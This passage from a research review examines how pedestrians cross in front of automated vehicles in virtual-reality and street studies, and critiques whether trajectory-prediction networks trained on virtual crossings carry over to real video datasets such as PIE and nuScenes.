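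The results for lane width and density are stronger, since they appear in the averages and in both models. Dense traffic has fewer long gaps, so people would have to wait longer even without any distortion from the headset. Street studies partly agree, though they covered ordinary traffic without AVs. Kalatian and Farooq cite video research by Rasouli and colleagues (2017) in which pedestrians paid more attention before crossing wider streets, and other studies that link crossing decisions to density. But Hamed (2001), who observed and interviewed people at real crossings, found no significant effect of traffic conditions on waiting time.

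### A larger experiment in two countries

Farooq's laboratory later repeated the comparison with researchers in Newcastle. *Spatial Differences in Pedestrian-AV Interactions in Future Urban Environments* (Farooq, Nazemi and colleagues, 2024) reports initial results from 428 people, 171 in Toronto and 257 in Newcastle, who crossed virtual copies of a street in their own city. The abstract gives 9,092 observations, but the archived data, *Virtual Reality Experiment to Study the Role of Social Conformity* (Farooq, Nazemi and colleagues, 2024), contain 9,262.

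Participants met ordinary cars, automated taxis with a roof sign, or AVs with a display for pedestrians. The hazard ratio for the taxis was 0.92, a small but statistically significant effect. If the hazard is constant, this effect would lengthen a 4 s wait by about a third of a second. The hazard ratio for AVs with a display was 0.97, not significantly different from 1.

Even the small effect is uncertain, because AVs affected waiting times differently in the two cities and the model does not include city as a variable. The same omission may have distorted the result for rain. People in both cities waited longer in rain, yet the combined model estimates shorter waits in rain. Newcastle had no snow scenarios, so its participants probably saw rain more often, and they generally waited less than people in Toronto. The estimate for rain may therefore reflect a difference between the cities rather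 than an effect of the weather.

The analysis also leaves out trials in which people did not finish crossing within 60 s (10% of trials in Toronto and 3% in Newcastle). Many of these were probably the most hesitant crossings, so excluding them could hide part of any effect of automation. A survival model can include people who were still waiting at the end, because their wait lasted at least that long. The published table also has errors. It gives snow a coefficient of −0.40 and a hazard ratio of 1.67, but exp(−0.40) is 0.67.

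Other virtual experiments suggest that pedestrians hesitate in front of AVs. *Wait or cross?* summarises one by Dommes and colleagues (2021), in which 30 younger and 30 older people in Versailles crossed a two-lane street in mixed traffic. They set off later and took longer to cross in front of an AV. However, when an AV gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane, they tended to accept shorter gaps. An AV that stops may therefore draw people out in front of a driver in the far lane who has not seen them.

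It is also unclear what a long wait means. Kalatian and Farooq treat it as a sign of distrust. In a Korean experiment with 200 young people, also summarised in *Wait or cross?*, those who felt more at risk did start later and then tended to hurry. But an earlier virtual study by Jayaraman and colleagues (2019) linked greater trust in AVs to longer waits. A person who trusts a car to stop may wait until it does, while someone who doubts it may cross early, when the car is still far away.

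### Cars with hidden drivers

The most direct street test uses an ordinary car with a hidden driver, and the results are mixed. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) describes three such experiments. In one, by Habibovic and colleagues (2018), people felt less comfortable crossing in front of the apparently driverless car. In the other two, by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) and Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), people crossed much as they did in front of a normal car.

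These findings are compatible, because people can feel uneasy and still cross when they otherwise would. But they do not support the idea that automation by itself makes people wait much longer. This may be because pedestrians often decide to cross before they know that the driver's seat is empty. An observational study by AlAdawy and colleagues (2019) found that most begin crossing before they can see the driver's face. Participants in the Toronto headset experiment, however, had just learned to look for an empty seat. That training may explain part of the disagreement, and the effect of automation could grow on real streets as people learn to recognise AVs.

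Hidden-driver experiments also have weaknesses. Jayaraman and colleagues note that the cars drive slowly for safety, which limits the situations researchers can test. The hidden driver also cannot brake in exactly the same way each time. Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, add that in most field studies with automated vehicles, participants are not allowed to walk into the road and instead signal their decision, for example with a gesture. The street evidence suggests that an empty driver's seat has no large effect at low speed, but it does not settle what happens at 50 km/h.

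Jayaraman and colleagues had 30 people, with an average age of 22.5, wear a headset and walk on a treadmill to cross a virtual two-lane, one-way road. They made 540 crossings in front of AVs that approached at 56 km/h and drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Defensive cars began reacting to a pedestrian at 50 m and aggressive ones at 10 m. The distribution of accepted gaps was similar to that in published observations of human-driven traffic on real streets, and people crossed at 1.68 m/s in the headset and 1.58 m/s on the street.

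They conclude that a model built on virtual AV encounters can apply to real traffic with or without drivers. But their comparison changes both the setting and the type of driver, since the virtual crossings had AVs and the real ones had human drivers. If the headset made people bolder and the AVs made them more cautious, the two effects could cancel out. Separating them would have required human-driven cars in the headset as well. The participants, unlike most pedestrians, also earned a bonus for crossing quickly and safely.

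### How the car drives

In *A distributed simulation study to investigate pedestrians' road-crossing decisions and head movements* (Lyu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), conducted at Leeds, 25 pedestrians in a CAVE each faced 32 approaching cars. A program drove half of the cars, and a person in a linked driving simulator took over the other half 60 m before the crossing point. All the cars looked the same, and the pedestrians did not know who was driving.

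When the car braked, people crossed in front of it in 92% of trials, whether a program or a person was driving. When it did not brake, they crossed in 27.5% of trials with a human driver and 19% with the program. Lyu and colleagues conclude that crossing decisions were similar. That fairly describes how often people crossed, although a 92% rate leaves little room for differences to appear.

The timing was less similar. When a human driver braked, pedestrians set off on average 4.3 s after the gap opened, compared with 5.6 s when the program braked hard and 6.7 s when it braked softly. Most human drivers began braking at about 60 m, while the program began at 40 m. Lyu and colleagues think the car's distance largely determined when pedestrians set off.

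In the Alcalá experiment on a real crosswalk, people crossed earlier when the car braked gently, whereas in the Leeds simulator they crossed earlier when it braked hard. The point at which braking began helps to explain this apparent contradiction. At Alcalá, gentle braking started much further away than hard braking. At Leeds, both started at 40 m, so the car that braked hard slowed down sooner and stopped 12 m from the pedestrian instead of 4 m. In both places, people seem to have responded to how early the car was clearly giving way. This is among the better supported findings about AVs, because it appears at a real crosswalk with a real automated car as well as in simulators. A simulated "AV effect" may therefore be only the effect of one braking program.

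### Encounters recorded on real streets

Recordings from developers' test cars could provide evidence from unstaged encounters. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, searched nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and found 137 adults who completed a crossing in front of the recording car. They divided the crossings into 1,875 one-second steps and modelled whether each person sped up or slowed down.

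In their model, people tended to speed up when the car was ahead of them and closing in, and when its image was growing quickly. They tended to slow down when the risk came from behind. The effect of the growing image, known as looming, fits laboratory models of gap acceptance. However, the model was right in only 58% of the test steps, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer.

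The study's definition of acceleration explains some of this. It divides the distance a pedestrian walks in a second by the distance expected at their current speed, and counts a ratio above 0.99 as acceleration. A steady walker has a ratio of about 1, so a tiny measurement error can change the label from "accelerate" to "decelerate". The paper's standard errors are also implausibly small for 1,312 training steps, so they give little reason to be confident in the individual effects.

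The study cannot confirm or contradict the longer waits in the Toronto simulator, because it starts once people are already crossing and has no comparison with human-driven cars. Al-Haideri and Farooq call the recording car an AV but do not state whether software or a person was driving it. If a person was driving, the 137 pedestrians reacted to a human-driven car covered with sensors.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so researchers can observe the encounters that virtual reality was meant to anticipate. The evidence so far is mostly about safety. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates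 New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Neither figure shows how pedestrians behave, because a low crash rate could mean that the taxis brake early, that people give them more room, or both. To test the Toronto result, researchers would need to film driverless taxis and ordinary cars passing the same crossings at similar speeds, and compare how long people wait and which gaps they take. The helicopter recordings of taxis in Phoenix show that such filming is possible, but Zhang and colleagues used them to measure only the vehicles.

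### What head movements reveal

Virtual and street evidence agree best on head movements. At Leeds, pedestrians turned their heads faster in the last 2 s before they stepped out than in trials where they let the car pass. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a last-moment check. The driver did not significantly affect how often people turned their heads before crossing.

Those pedestrians stood at the kerb and knew that cars would come only from the right. In *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* (Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, 2025), 36 people in headsets walked up to a series of two-lane roads on a treadmill that moves in every direction. A car with an empty driver's seat could come from either side at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h, and it set off when the person was 5.5 m from the kerb.

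The researchers tested how well head-turning and walking speed distinguished people who crossed in front of the car from those who waited. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen crossing scores higher than a randomly chosen wait, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation.

| Time since the car could first be seen | Head-turning | Walking speed |
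|---|---|---|
| first 3 s | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| between 5 and 6 s, around the time people reached the kerb | 0.77 | 0.99 |

People who had decided to cross turned quickly to check the other side of the road, while those who had decided to wait kept watching the car. This also explains why Jayaraman and colleagues found gaze nearly useless for predicting crossings. They measured how much of the previous second people spent looking at the cars, and people look at them whether they plan to cross or to wait.

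The treadmill may exaggerate the head's advantage as an early sign of a pedestrian's decision. People on it walked at 0.95 m/s, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 m/s on real streets, and took about twice as long to stop, because it carries anyone who stops back to the centre. Someone who slows down faster on a real pavement would reveal the decision to wait sooner. The size of the early difference also depends somewhat on how the researchers smooth the head data, and with some settings it is not significant.

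Street studies of ordinary traffic confirm the basic pattern that head movements reveal whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Theisen and colleagues cite Kloeden and colleagues (2014), who attached motion sensors to the heads of people walking along a pavement. On average, they could detect that someone would turn to cross 3.8 s before the person clearly changed direction. People who were going to stop for a car kept looking at it, as people did on the treadmill. Street studies still need to test whether head movements reveal the decision earlier than walking speed does, and whether the pattern holds around driverless cars.

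A car could use this signal if its cameras can detect it. Earlier systems estimated head direction from images with an average error of about 20 degrees, which is small compared with the swing of about 120 degrees that people on the treadmill made when they first looked the wrong way. Other parts of the body also provide clues. When Schmidt and Färber (2009) showed people videos of real pedestrians, the viewers' predictions were significantly worse when the whole body was hidden, but not when only the head or only the legs were.

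### Displays that tell pedestrians the car will yield

Since an AV has no driver to wave people across, many designers have proposed lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car, which researchers call external human-machine interfaces. Lyu and colleagues report that some experiments found these displays resolve ambiguity and raise trust, while others found no significant effect on crossing decisions. Dey and colleagues (2020) tested displays together with braking and found that braking mattered more.

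The Toronto and Newcastle experiment fits this pattern. Taxis with a roof sign made people wait slightly longer than ordinary cars did (hazard ratio 0.92), while AVs with a display had no significant effect (0.97). This doesn't prove that the display removed people's hesitation, because the two ratios are close and Farooq and colleagues do not test the difference between them.

The strongest reason for caution comes from an experiment at a real crosswalk at Alcalá. The light strip that sped up people's decisions in virtual reality when the car braked hard had no significant effect there. This contradicts the virtual reality result for one display, but the experiment was small and the car had a person at the wheel.

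### When other people are crossing too

Most virtual streets contain a single pedestrian, which is rare on real streets. The Toronto and Newcastle experiment placed a computer-controlled figure at the kerb, and its behaviour affected when participants started to cross far more than whether the car was automated. When the figure stood still, participants waited longer (hazard ratio 0.57), which with a constant hazard would turn a 4 s wait into one of about 7 s. When it ran across, they set off sooner (hazard ratio 1.28). A figure that crossed cautiously had no significant effect. Many participants at first expected the standing figure to cross and planned to follow it, then gave up after a few seconds and decided for themselves.

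In ordinary traffic, Hamed found that group size affected how long people waited at real crossings, which supports the idea that others influence a pedestrian. In the AV experiments by Tran and Parker, people who shared the pavement with another pedestrian were unsure which of them the AV would let cross, and people facing several vehicles were unsure which one would yield. A driver can settle this with a nod, but pedestrians may see a "safe to cross" display that was meant for someone else.

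In *You'll Never Walk Alone*, Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025) varied the distance between pedestrians in virtual reality. They conclude that designers of AV displays should take account of other people nearby and whether the pedestrian can see them. These experiments did not test whether people on a real street misread an AV's signal to somebody else. A scripted figure is also a poor substitute for a stranger who may be watching the participant for a cue at the same time.

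## What happened when a model developed on virtual reality data was tried on PIE?

With enough recorded crossings, developers can also train a network to forecast where a pedestrian will be in the next second or two. If virtual crossings are similar enough to real ones, a network trained on virtual data should also work on the street.

Kalatian and Farooq came close to testing how far virtual reality findings transfer to real video. They developed a prediction network on their Toronto headset recordings, then tried it on the 47 mid-block unsignalised crossings they had found in PIE. They released the study as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *Transportation Research Part C* in January 2022. Kim, Lee and colleagues had already trained part of a network on virtual crossings and tested the whole network on PIE in their 2020 paper, *Pedestrian Intention Prediction for Autonomous Driving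 Using a Multiple Stakeholder Perspective Model*.

Kalatian and Farooq divide an encounter into three parts: the pedestrian waits, the pedestrian crosses, and the car reacts. Their waiting-time study covered the first part, and this one covers the second. They argue that most earlier networks learned only from people's past positions, often in footage of crowds. Such a network may suit a railway station, but it has no information about the road or its cars.

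### How the network works

Kalatian and Farooq call their network Aux-LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a recurrent network, so it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. Learned functions called gates determine how much of the memory to keep and how much of the new input to add.

Aux-LSTM reads a crossing in steps of 0.1 s. At each step, its recurrent layers receive the pedestrian's two coordinates, the direction of the head and the distance to the approaching vehicles. The road and the weather stay the same throughout a crossing, so the network adds them afterwards, in dense layers, where every node is connected to every input:

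summary = LSTM layers (positions, head directions, distances)

predicted path = dense layers (summary, road, traffic, weather)

The added context is road type, lane width, speed limit, traffic flow, weather and time of day. Kalatian and Farooq chose only variables that an AV could get from its own sensors, and left out the scenarios with human-driven cars.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, here the mean squared difference between predicted and actual coordinates. Aux-LSTM computes this loss twice, once on the final prediction and once on a prediction taken straight from the recurrent layers. Without the second loss, the recurrent layers would receive corrections only through the dense layers above them. Kalatian and Farooq added it to make training smoother and to limit overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new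 ones.

For comparison, they trained a plain LSTM on the same sequences, without context. They cut the crossings into samples in two ways. Time-based samples contain 1 or 2 s of walking, from which the network predicts the next 1 or 2 s. An AV would use the network like this, updating its forecast as it receives new observations. Distance-based samples contain the first 30%, 50% or 70% of the way across, and the network predicts the rest.

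Kalatian and Farooq tried up to 243 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and nodes, for each type of sample. They chose among them by eightfold cross-validation, which divides the data into eight parts, trains on seven, measures the error on the eighth and repeats this for each part. They then tested the chosen networks on the 20% of the data they had set aside.

### Errors on the virtual crossings

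The headset experiment had produced 3,276 crossings, which gave up to 58,654 time-based samples. The errors are root mean squared errors in metres over all predicted steps:

| Seconds observed and predicted | Validation error, plain LSTM | Validation error, Aux-LSTM | Test error, plain LSTM | Test error, Aux-LSTM | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 7% |
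| 1 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 12% |

An error of 0.26 m is about how far a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves in a fifth of a second. Aux-LSTM reduces the error by a modest 2 to 5 cm, but it does so in all three cases.

The distance-based results are less consistent. The plain LSTM was more accurate at all three distances in cross-validation, but Aux-LSTM was more accurate on the test data. Kalatian and Farooq report test gains of 2%, 6% and 17%. However, the errors they list for the first case, 0.3307 m for the plain LSTM and 0.3284 m for Aux-LSTM, give a gain of only 0.7%. They suggest that context keeps the network from relying too heavily on the recorded movements.

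That does not explain why every network did so much worse on the test data than on the validation data. The time-based test errors are 1.5 to 3.3 times the validation errors, and for one distance-based network the ratio is more than 5. Kalatian and Farooq describe the test figures as mean errors "over 100 epochs", where an epoch is one pass through the training data. If they averaged the errors over all 100 passes, the figures include early passes, when the network had learned little. The validation errors may also be too low because the same people appear in the training and validation data. Each adult crossed up to 30 times and met every scenario twice, so a network could learn a person's habits from the training data and use them on the validation data.

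The plain LSTM lacks the Aux-LSTM's dense layers and second loss as well as its context data, so the gain may come partly from a larger network that is easier to train. To isolate the effect of context, Kalatian and Farooq could have kept the full Aux-LSTM and shuffled the road and weather values between crossings. They also report no result for the simplest forecast, that the pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

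Kalatian and Farooq tested how much head direction and vehicle distance contribute by training networks with and without each of them. Adding both to the time-based Aux-LSTM cut its validation error by between 17% and 32%. Adding distance alone, though, increased the error in all three cases, and adding head direction alone reduced it in only one. Inputs can be more useful together, since a glance to the side is more informative when a car is near. But the uneven pattern may also come from differences between training runs, and Kalatian and Farooq don't report how much the results varied from run to run.

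### Why snow and darkness made prediction harder

To find out which conditions make a path hard to predict, Kalatian and Farooq applied Shapley values to the network that observes 1 s and predicts 1 s. In their waiting-time study these values divided up the predicted wait. Here they divide up the prediction error, so a positive value means that a condition makes the forecast worse. For a condition i among n conditions, the formula is:

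value of i = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ error with S and i − error with S ]

Here |S| is the number of conditions in the group. With only two conditions, the formula averages the error a condition adds on its own and the error it adds when the other is present. Suppose the error is 0.20 m on a clear day, 0.26 m in snow, 0.24 m at night and 0.34 m on a snowy night. Snow adds 0.06 m by day and 0.10 m at night, so its value is 0.08 m. Night adds 0.04 m in clear weather and 0.08 m in snow, so its value is 0.06 m. The two values sum to 0.14 m, the whole rise in error from a clear day to a snowy night.

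In the Toronto data, snow had the largest effect on the error, raising it in every snowy crossing. Darkness raised it in most night crossings. Errors were smaller with low speed limits and light traffic, and larger on two-way roads with a median. Lane width had no consistent effect.

Kalatian and Farooq think that people walked more erratically when they could not see far, and more predictably when slow or sparse traffic put them under less stress. They recommend that developers of AV datasets record more varied weather, light and traffic. The results do not show that people walked erratically, though, because errors in metres also grow when people walk faster and cover more ground each second. Their sample forecasts for distance-based networks were least accurate for fast walkers, so participants who simply hurried in fast traffic would have produced the same effect.

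Virtual snow can block the view, but the laboratory floor stays dry, so nobody has to watch their footing as they would in real snow. How much real snow affects the predictions is unknown, and testing on PIE could not show this because its makers filmed only in dry weather.

### The network on PIE

Because PIE lacks several of the measurements, Kalatian and Farooq had to change most of the network's inputs:

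| | Virtual crossings | PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Position | metres | pixels in the camera picture |
| Other values at each step | head direction, distance to vehicles | speed of the filming car |
| Context | road type, lane width, speed limit, traffic flow, weather, time of day | road type, number of lanes, speed of the car when the pedestrian first came into view |
| Crossings | 3,276 | 47 |
| Time-based samples | up to 58,654 | up to 2,051 |

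Road type is the only context that both versions share. Even position differs, because the simulator's coordinates give a person's location on the road, while PIE's give their location in an image taken from a car that may be moving. On PIE, the network therefore has to predict the combined effect of the pedestrian's steps and the car's movement, and the car's speed carries information about both.

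Kalatian and Farooq then trained the network on PIE from the beginning. These are the validation errors, in pixels, for the centre of the box around the pedestrian:

| Seconds observed and predicted | Plain LSTM | Aux-LSTM | Gain on PIE | Gain on virtual data, positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 38 | 31 | 18% | 29% |
| 1 and 2 | 79 | 45 | 43% | 51% |
| 2 and 1 | 45 | 30 | 33% | 41% |

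The last column comes from the virtual networks that received neither head direction nor distance, which are the closest equivalent to the PIE version. The gains follow the same order in the virtual and PIE data. Aux-LSTM helps most when the network predicts 2 s from 1 s of walking, and least when it predicts 1 s from 1 s. If the PIE errors are reliable, this agreement is the study's best evidence that any result carried over from virtual reality to video.

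The network's errors on virtual and real crossings can't be compared directly, because a pixel in PIE's video has no fixed length in metres. Its relative gains over the plain LSTM are easier to compare, but they also depend on how badly the LSTM did.

### How reliable are the PIE errors?

The 47 crossings yield 2,051 samples because the samples overlap. Lengthening the window from 2 to 3 s reduces the number of samples by 470, exactly ten per crossing, so a new sample must start every 0.1 s. Two neighbouring 2 s samples therefore share 95% of their content. Together, the samples cover about five minutes of walking.

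Overlap between samples does little harm if all samples from one pedestrian stay in the same fold of the cross-validation. Kalatian and Farooq do not state whether they divided the samples this way. If they divided them at random, about 98% of the validation samples would have a direct neighbour in the training data that contained every position the network had to predict. A low error would then show only that the network can recall a path it has already seen.

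A random division would also exaggerate the benefit of context. The road type, the number of lanes and the car's initial speed never change within one crossing. Few of the 47 crossings are likely to have the same combination, so the network could use these values to identify which crossing a sample comes from. Context would then improve the forecasts even if it had no influence on how people walk. This is less of a problem in the virtual data, because dozens of crossings share the same scenario.

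The virtual results show how much validation errors can overstate a network's performance. With all inputs included, Aux-LSTM reduced the validation error by 24%, 37% and 16%, but the test error by only 7%, 12% and 12%. For PIE, Kalatian and Farooq report only cross-validation, which they also used to choose the settings. With only 47 crossings, a 20% test set would have held about nine people, too few to be convincing.

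The plain LSTM also seems to have been a weak baseline on PIE. When predicting 2 s from 1 s of data, its error on its own training data was 95 pixels, against 44 for Aux-LSTM, so it had not learned even the crossings it trained on. Aux-LSTM's largest gain, 43%, was in this case, and better training of the plain LSTM might have removed much of it. Kalatian and Farooq also report the same loss, 2,031, for Aux-LSTM in this case and for the plain LSTM that predicts 1 s from 2 s, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

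Kim and colleagues list earlier results on PIE for a Kalman filter, a standard method that in its linear form projects the current movement forward. After half a second of observation, its mean squared error for forecasts up to 1 s ahead was 477, which gives a root mean squared error of about 22 pixels. That is lower than Aux-LSTM's 31 pixels, but the samples differ. Many of PIE's pedestrians stand still or walk along the pavement, and they are easier to predict than someone crossing in front of the car. Running the filter on the same 47 crossings would have shown whether Aux-LSTM learned more than the current direction of travel.

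### A transferred design and a transferred model

Even if the PIE errors are accurate, they don't show whether what a network learns from virtual reality data holds on real video, which matters most to a developer. Kalatian and Farooq kept the network's design, which includes its layers, losses and settings, but discarded its weights, the numbers it learns from data. Whatever the network had learned about how people cross was in those weights. In the abstract of the journal version, they accurately describe the framework as "trained and applied" on the video data, but in their conclusions they present the PIE step as showing that the model generalises.

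The PIE step provides no evidence about the behavioural gap, the difference between what people do in a virtual scene and in the equivalent real one, because the network was trained again on street video. Suppose people walked 10% more slowly in virtual reality than on the street. A network with weights learned in virtual reality would predict that a person covers 1.26 m in the next second instead of 1.4 m, and the 14 cm error would reveal the difference. A network trained again on street video learns the street's walking speed, so that error disappears. The PIE step would therefore have given much the same result whether or not the virtual pedestrians behaved realistically.

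A test of the learned behaviour would apply the trained network to real crossings without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. Fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one source continues training on another, is a less strict test. Kalatian and Farooq leave zero-shot transfer to future work, and suggest working with computer vision experts to extract the missing features from an AV dataset before applying the network trained on virtual data. PIE makes this difficult because a network trained on metres, head directions and distances cannot use pixels and car speeds. They also searched lidar datasets, which give positions in metres, but found few mid-block crossings.

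The design carried over fairly well. For four of the six PIE networks, the search chose the same settings that had worked best on the virtual data, and the other two each differed in one setting. Kalatian and Farooq conclude that developers can use the structure found in virtual reality on video without searching again. Skipping the search would help because a full one means training up to 243 networks eight times each, and with only 47 crossings, settings can easily score best by luck.

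Some of this agreement comes from the limits of the search. All six networks on each dataset had 100 nodes, the largest number tried, and trained on batches of 32 samples, the smallest. None used dropout, which switches off random nodes during training to prevent memorising. The best settings for the two datasets might have differed if Kalatian and Farooq had allowed larger networks. It is also surprising that the networks needed no protection against memorising with 47 crossings, though this would make sense if neighbouring samples were in both the training and validation data.

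The study supports using virtual reality to design a prediction network. Researchers can record thousands of virtual crossings, find out which inputs seem useful and settle on a design before they turn to scarce real data. The study does not show that training on virtual crossings improves predictions about real pedestrians, because the PIE networks were not trained on any virtual crossings.

Kim and colleagues transferred weights learned in virtual reality to a model for PIE. They first trained a module on data from 39 people who each crossed a virtual street 54 times. It learned to predict each person's position from the car's speed, its distance and the direction of the person's head. They then built this module into a larger network that takes PIE's video, bounding boxes and car speeds as input. Since PIE doesn't include head directions or distances, the larger network had to convert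 image features into a form the module could use.

For forecasts up to 1.5 s ahead, the mean squared error was 565 with the module and 588 without it, a 4% reduction that lowers the root mean squared error by about half a pixel. Removing the module also made the network smaller, so some of this gain may not come from the virtual crossings. A fairer comparison would have kept the module but started it with random weights. Most of the improvement over the earlier best result, 636, came from the rest of the network, which received no virtual data.

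### How later researchers have used the study

Two later papers that cite Kalatian and Farooq neither repeat the PIE step nor treat it as evidence of transfer. Mukoya and colleagues borrowed only the filters that pick out crossings in lidar datasets, and used them to find real scenes for testing a network that had been trained further on virtual data. That test is much closer to the experiment that Kalatian and Farooq postponed.

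*Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* cites the study for its use of road and weather variables. The paper comes closest to repeating the study's virtual reality part, using a similar design on new data. Fifty-one people crossed a virtual street without lanes or kerbs while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. LSTM layers processed their movements, and later layers added the context: the angle of approach, the number and spacing of the shuttles, whether the shuttle gave way, and whether it showed a signal.

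The researchers avoided two of the weaknesses in the Toronto comparison by keeping each participant's data in only one of the training, validation and test sets and by comparing networks of similar size. Context reduced the average error over the next 2 s by 2.6% and the error at the end of the 2 s by 5.2%, from 23.9 to 22.7 cm. It slightly worsened forecasts up to 1 s ahead and improved those 1.5 s or more ahead, which fits the larger gain that Kalatian and Farooq found when their network predicted 2 s ahead. A person's recent movement is a good guide to the next few steps, and the surroundings matter more after that.

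The value of head direction shrank much more. In the Toronto data, adding it to a plain LSTM that already knew the vehicle's distance cut the validation error by 17% to 47%. In the shuttle experiment, the best encoding of head direction cut the final error by 3%, and the best encoding of eye direction cut it by 4%. The tasks differ, and the shuttle network also received the pedestrian's speed, which may explain some of the gap. But a gap this large would also be expected if the same people appeared in both the Toronto training and validation data.

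Like Kalatian and Farooq's network, the one trained in the shuttle experiment could not be applied to real pedestrians. It needs both eye movements and walking paths as inputs, and no public dataset records the two together around AVs.

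## Does adding human behaviour from virtual reality improve predictions of real traffic?

Kalatian and Farooq discarded the weights their network had learned in virtual reality before they turned to PIE, and Kim and colleagues kept only one small module. Other researchers have trained whole models on recordings of people in virtual scenes. Some tested the model on recordings of real people or streets, while others tested it on virtual recordings they had held back. The second kind of test shows whether the model works for other people in the same headset, but not whether it works on a road.

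### Extra training on virtual jaywalkers

Mukoya and colleagues trained a model on real traffic, continued training it on people in JaywalkerVR, and compared the two versions on real recordings. Their virtual dataset, CARLA-VR, has 572 scenes of 10 to 30 s, with 12,702 frames in total. That count fits the two frames a second they used for training rather than the 20 they recorded, so the dataset covers about an hour and three quarters of traffic. CARLA's autopilot drove the cars, except in the car-park scenes, where a person steered them.

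The model, AgentFormer, takes in a map and the past positions of everyone in a scene, and produces ten possible futures. Mukoya and colleagues first trained it on nuScenes and then fine-tuned it on CARLA-VR. Because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, it needs far less data than training from scratch, but it may move the weights away from values that suited the old data.

Mukoya and colleagues tested both versions on the general nuScenes prediction data, on nuScenes scenes that resembled their virtual situations, and on CARLA-VR. They used Kalatian and Farooq's filters to find the similar scenes. The table gives each result before and after fine-tuning.

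| Measure | General real scenes | Interactive real scenes | Virtual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, each road user separately | 1.23 → 1.44 m (+17%) | 1.27 → 1.13 m (−11%) | 1.14 → 0.93 m (−18%) |
| Error at the end of the forecast, separately | 2.72 → 3.11 m (+14%) | 2.83 → 2.46 m (−13%) | 2.72 → 2.15 m (−21%) |
| Average error, whole scene | 2.40 → 2.70 m (+12%) | 2.60 → 2.27 m (−13%) | 1.93 → 1.62 m (−16%) |
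| Error at the end, whole scene | 5.91 → 6.53 m (+11%) | 6.47 → 5.38 m (−17%) | 5.15 → 4.12 m (−20%) |
| Collision rate in the forecasts | 0.128 → 0.119 (−7%) | 0.317 → 0.302 (−5%) | 0.327 → 0.286 (−13%) |

The first two rows use the best of the ten forecasts for each road user, so a score can combine the third forecast for the pedestrian with the seventh for the car. The whole-scene rows use the same forecast for everyone, which makes them a better test of whether the model correctly predicts who gives way to whom.

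Fine-tuning improved every measure on the real interactive scenes. On the general scenes it made the forecasts less accurate, although they contained fewer collisions. Mukoya and colleagues argue that nuScenes consists mostly of simple situations and that the interactive ones matter more for safety. That is a reasonable priority, but a car meets both kinds. If fine-tuning adds 0.21 m of error in general scenes and removes 0.14 m in interactive ones, it lowers the average error only when more than about 60% of scenes are interactive. A developer could keep both versions and switch between them, or mix real and virtual examples during training so that the weights change less. Mukoya and colleagues tested neither option.

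The improvement may not come from how people behaved in the headset. Public driving data contain few encounters in which a pedestrian and a car compete for the same space, so almost any extra examples of people giving way might have helped. A fair comparison would have given AgentFormer the same amount of extra training on computer-scripted pedestrians, or on interactive nuScenes scenes set aside for the purpose. The errors also seem to be averaged over all road users, including vehicles, so part of the improvement may come from the network learning how CARLA's autopilot drives.

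The lower collision rate is also hard to interpret. It counts collisions between forecast paths, and presumably hardly any of the real encounters ended in a collision. Even after fine-tuning, the rate in interactive scenes is still about 0.30. In the general scenes, the forecasts collided less but became less accurate, as would happen if the network had learned to expect too much waiting. Many people wait longer in a headset than on the street, so the network may have learned this difference from the virtual reality data, but the published figures can't confirm it.

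Mukoya and colleagues do not report how many interactive scenes they found, but the number is probably small, because Kalatian and Farooq's filters left only 200 nuScenes pedestrians, some of them in car parks. Mukoya and colleagues also do not say whether AgentFormer's first round of training included these scenes, or how much the results vary between training runs. A 5% change in the collision rate could easily be due to chance. The drop in forecasting error is larger and appears in all four measures.

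The result still counts in favour of virtual reality. If headset users had behaved very differently from real pedestrians in close encounters, fine-tuning on their data should have made forecasts of real close encounters worse. This is also better evidence than the survey by Weng and colleagues, in which viewers judged whether virtual paths looked real. But the test is too coarse to detect the distortions that the direct comparisons found, because a pedestrian who sets off 0.4 s late is about 56 cm behind, half the 1.13 m error that remained after fine-tuning.

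### Real images, but a different task

JaywalkerVR tracked only the headset, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the whole body in *Pedestrian Motion Reconstruction*. For their PMR dataset, 54 volunteers wore a headset and a motion-capture suit, and a computer figure in CARLA copied their movements in real time. The system also tracked real objects such as a suitcase, so that volunteers could carry them through the virtual street, a setup the researchers call mixed reality. The 12 scenarios include stepping out from a blind spot, seeking help from passing vehicles and witnessing a collision.

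For each encounter, the computer rendered six videos from outside viewpoints, one from the pedestrian's viewpoint, and two laser scans. The published total of 12,138 sequences counts each outside view separately, so there are 2,023 different recordings. At the average frame rate, these last a little over nine hours in total.

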